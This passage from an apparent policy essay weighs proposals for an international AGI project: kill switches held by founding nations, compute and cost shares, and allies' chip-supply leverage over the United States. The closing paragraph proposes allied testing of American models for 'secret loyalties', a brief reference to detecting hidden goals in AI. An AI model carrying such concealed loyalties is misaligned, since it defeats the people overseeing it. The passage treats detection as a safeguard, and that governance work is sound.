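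A country that abandoned an AGI project could do serious harm. MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States and give every founding country's leader access to kill switches. If any leader could use the switches alone, one hostile or careless government could stop the whole project. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce that danger, but they would have to agree quickly in a crisis.

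The kill switches would also cover only the project's own chips. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If the project used 20% of the world's compute, half of it in the United States, switching off the American half would leave the country with about 62% of the world's compute. American companies could use that to continue alone, especially if they had already copied the model. The switches would be a stronger restraint if the project used most of America's advanced chips.

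Under Bostrom's model, the US government could take over an American AI company. Foreign investors could sue, and wealthy American shareholders might also oppose the seizure, but these obstacles are useful only against a government that still obeys its courts.

### Why the United States might join, and what allies can offer

MacAskill lists several reasons for the United States to share control. Allies could pay part of the cost, supply researchers and guarantee a supply of chips, and some American experts might be more willing to work for an international project than for a purely national one.

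Money is probably the weakest of these reasons. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If nobody pays for the 10% reserved for countries in good standing, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost (52 ÷ 90), or $578 billion, but receive 52% of the profits. Private investors might offer better terms without asking for votes on how to use the AI.

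A guaranteed supply of chips is worth more, because money cannot quickly replace a factory in Taiwan or a lithography machine from the Netherlands. If American compute grew as fast as the world total has, a year without new chips would leave the United States with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. But a cutoff would also hurt the allies and invite American retaliation. The allies' leverage would shrink once the United States had enough chips to build AGI, so they would need to negotiate before then.

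European countries were in a much weaker position in the 1960s. They considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated together for the best terms they could get. The allies could also negotiate together, and they have more to offer. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition first and then approach the United States. He also mentions harsher threats, including selling chip-making equipment to China, banning their own citizens from American AI projects, and even war. Selling the equipment would weaken the allies' own defence against China, and Washington would have little reason to believe a threat of war from countries it protects.

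MacAskill thinks American leaders would be more likely to join a democratic coalition if they expected an intelligence explosion, because allies might then make more extreme threats and the potential gains would be much larger. But the same belief could lead them to act alone, since sharing control would mean giving up part of a lead that might be permanent. Allies might also worry that the coalition would split after winning, with the United States outgrowing the rest.

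In 1962 the US government committed itself to a shared satellite system without much foreign pressure, because sharing served its Cold War aims. In 2026 US officials firmly opposed global governance of AI. That makes a joint AGI project unlikely soon, but allies can still ask for some of the safeguards it would provide. For example, the Dutch and South Korean governments could offer long-term supplies of lithography machines and memory in exchange for letting allied testers check American models for secret loyalties. The US government would keep control of its AI, but it would be harder for one person to seize that control.
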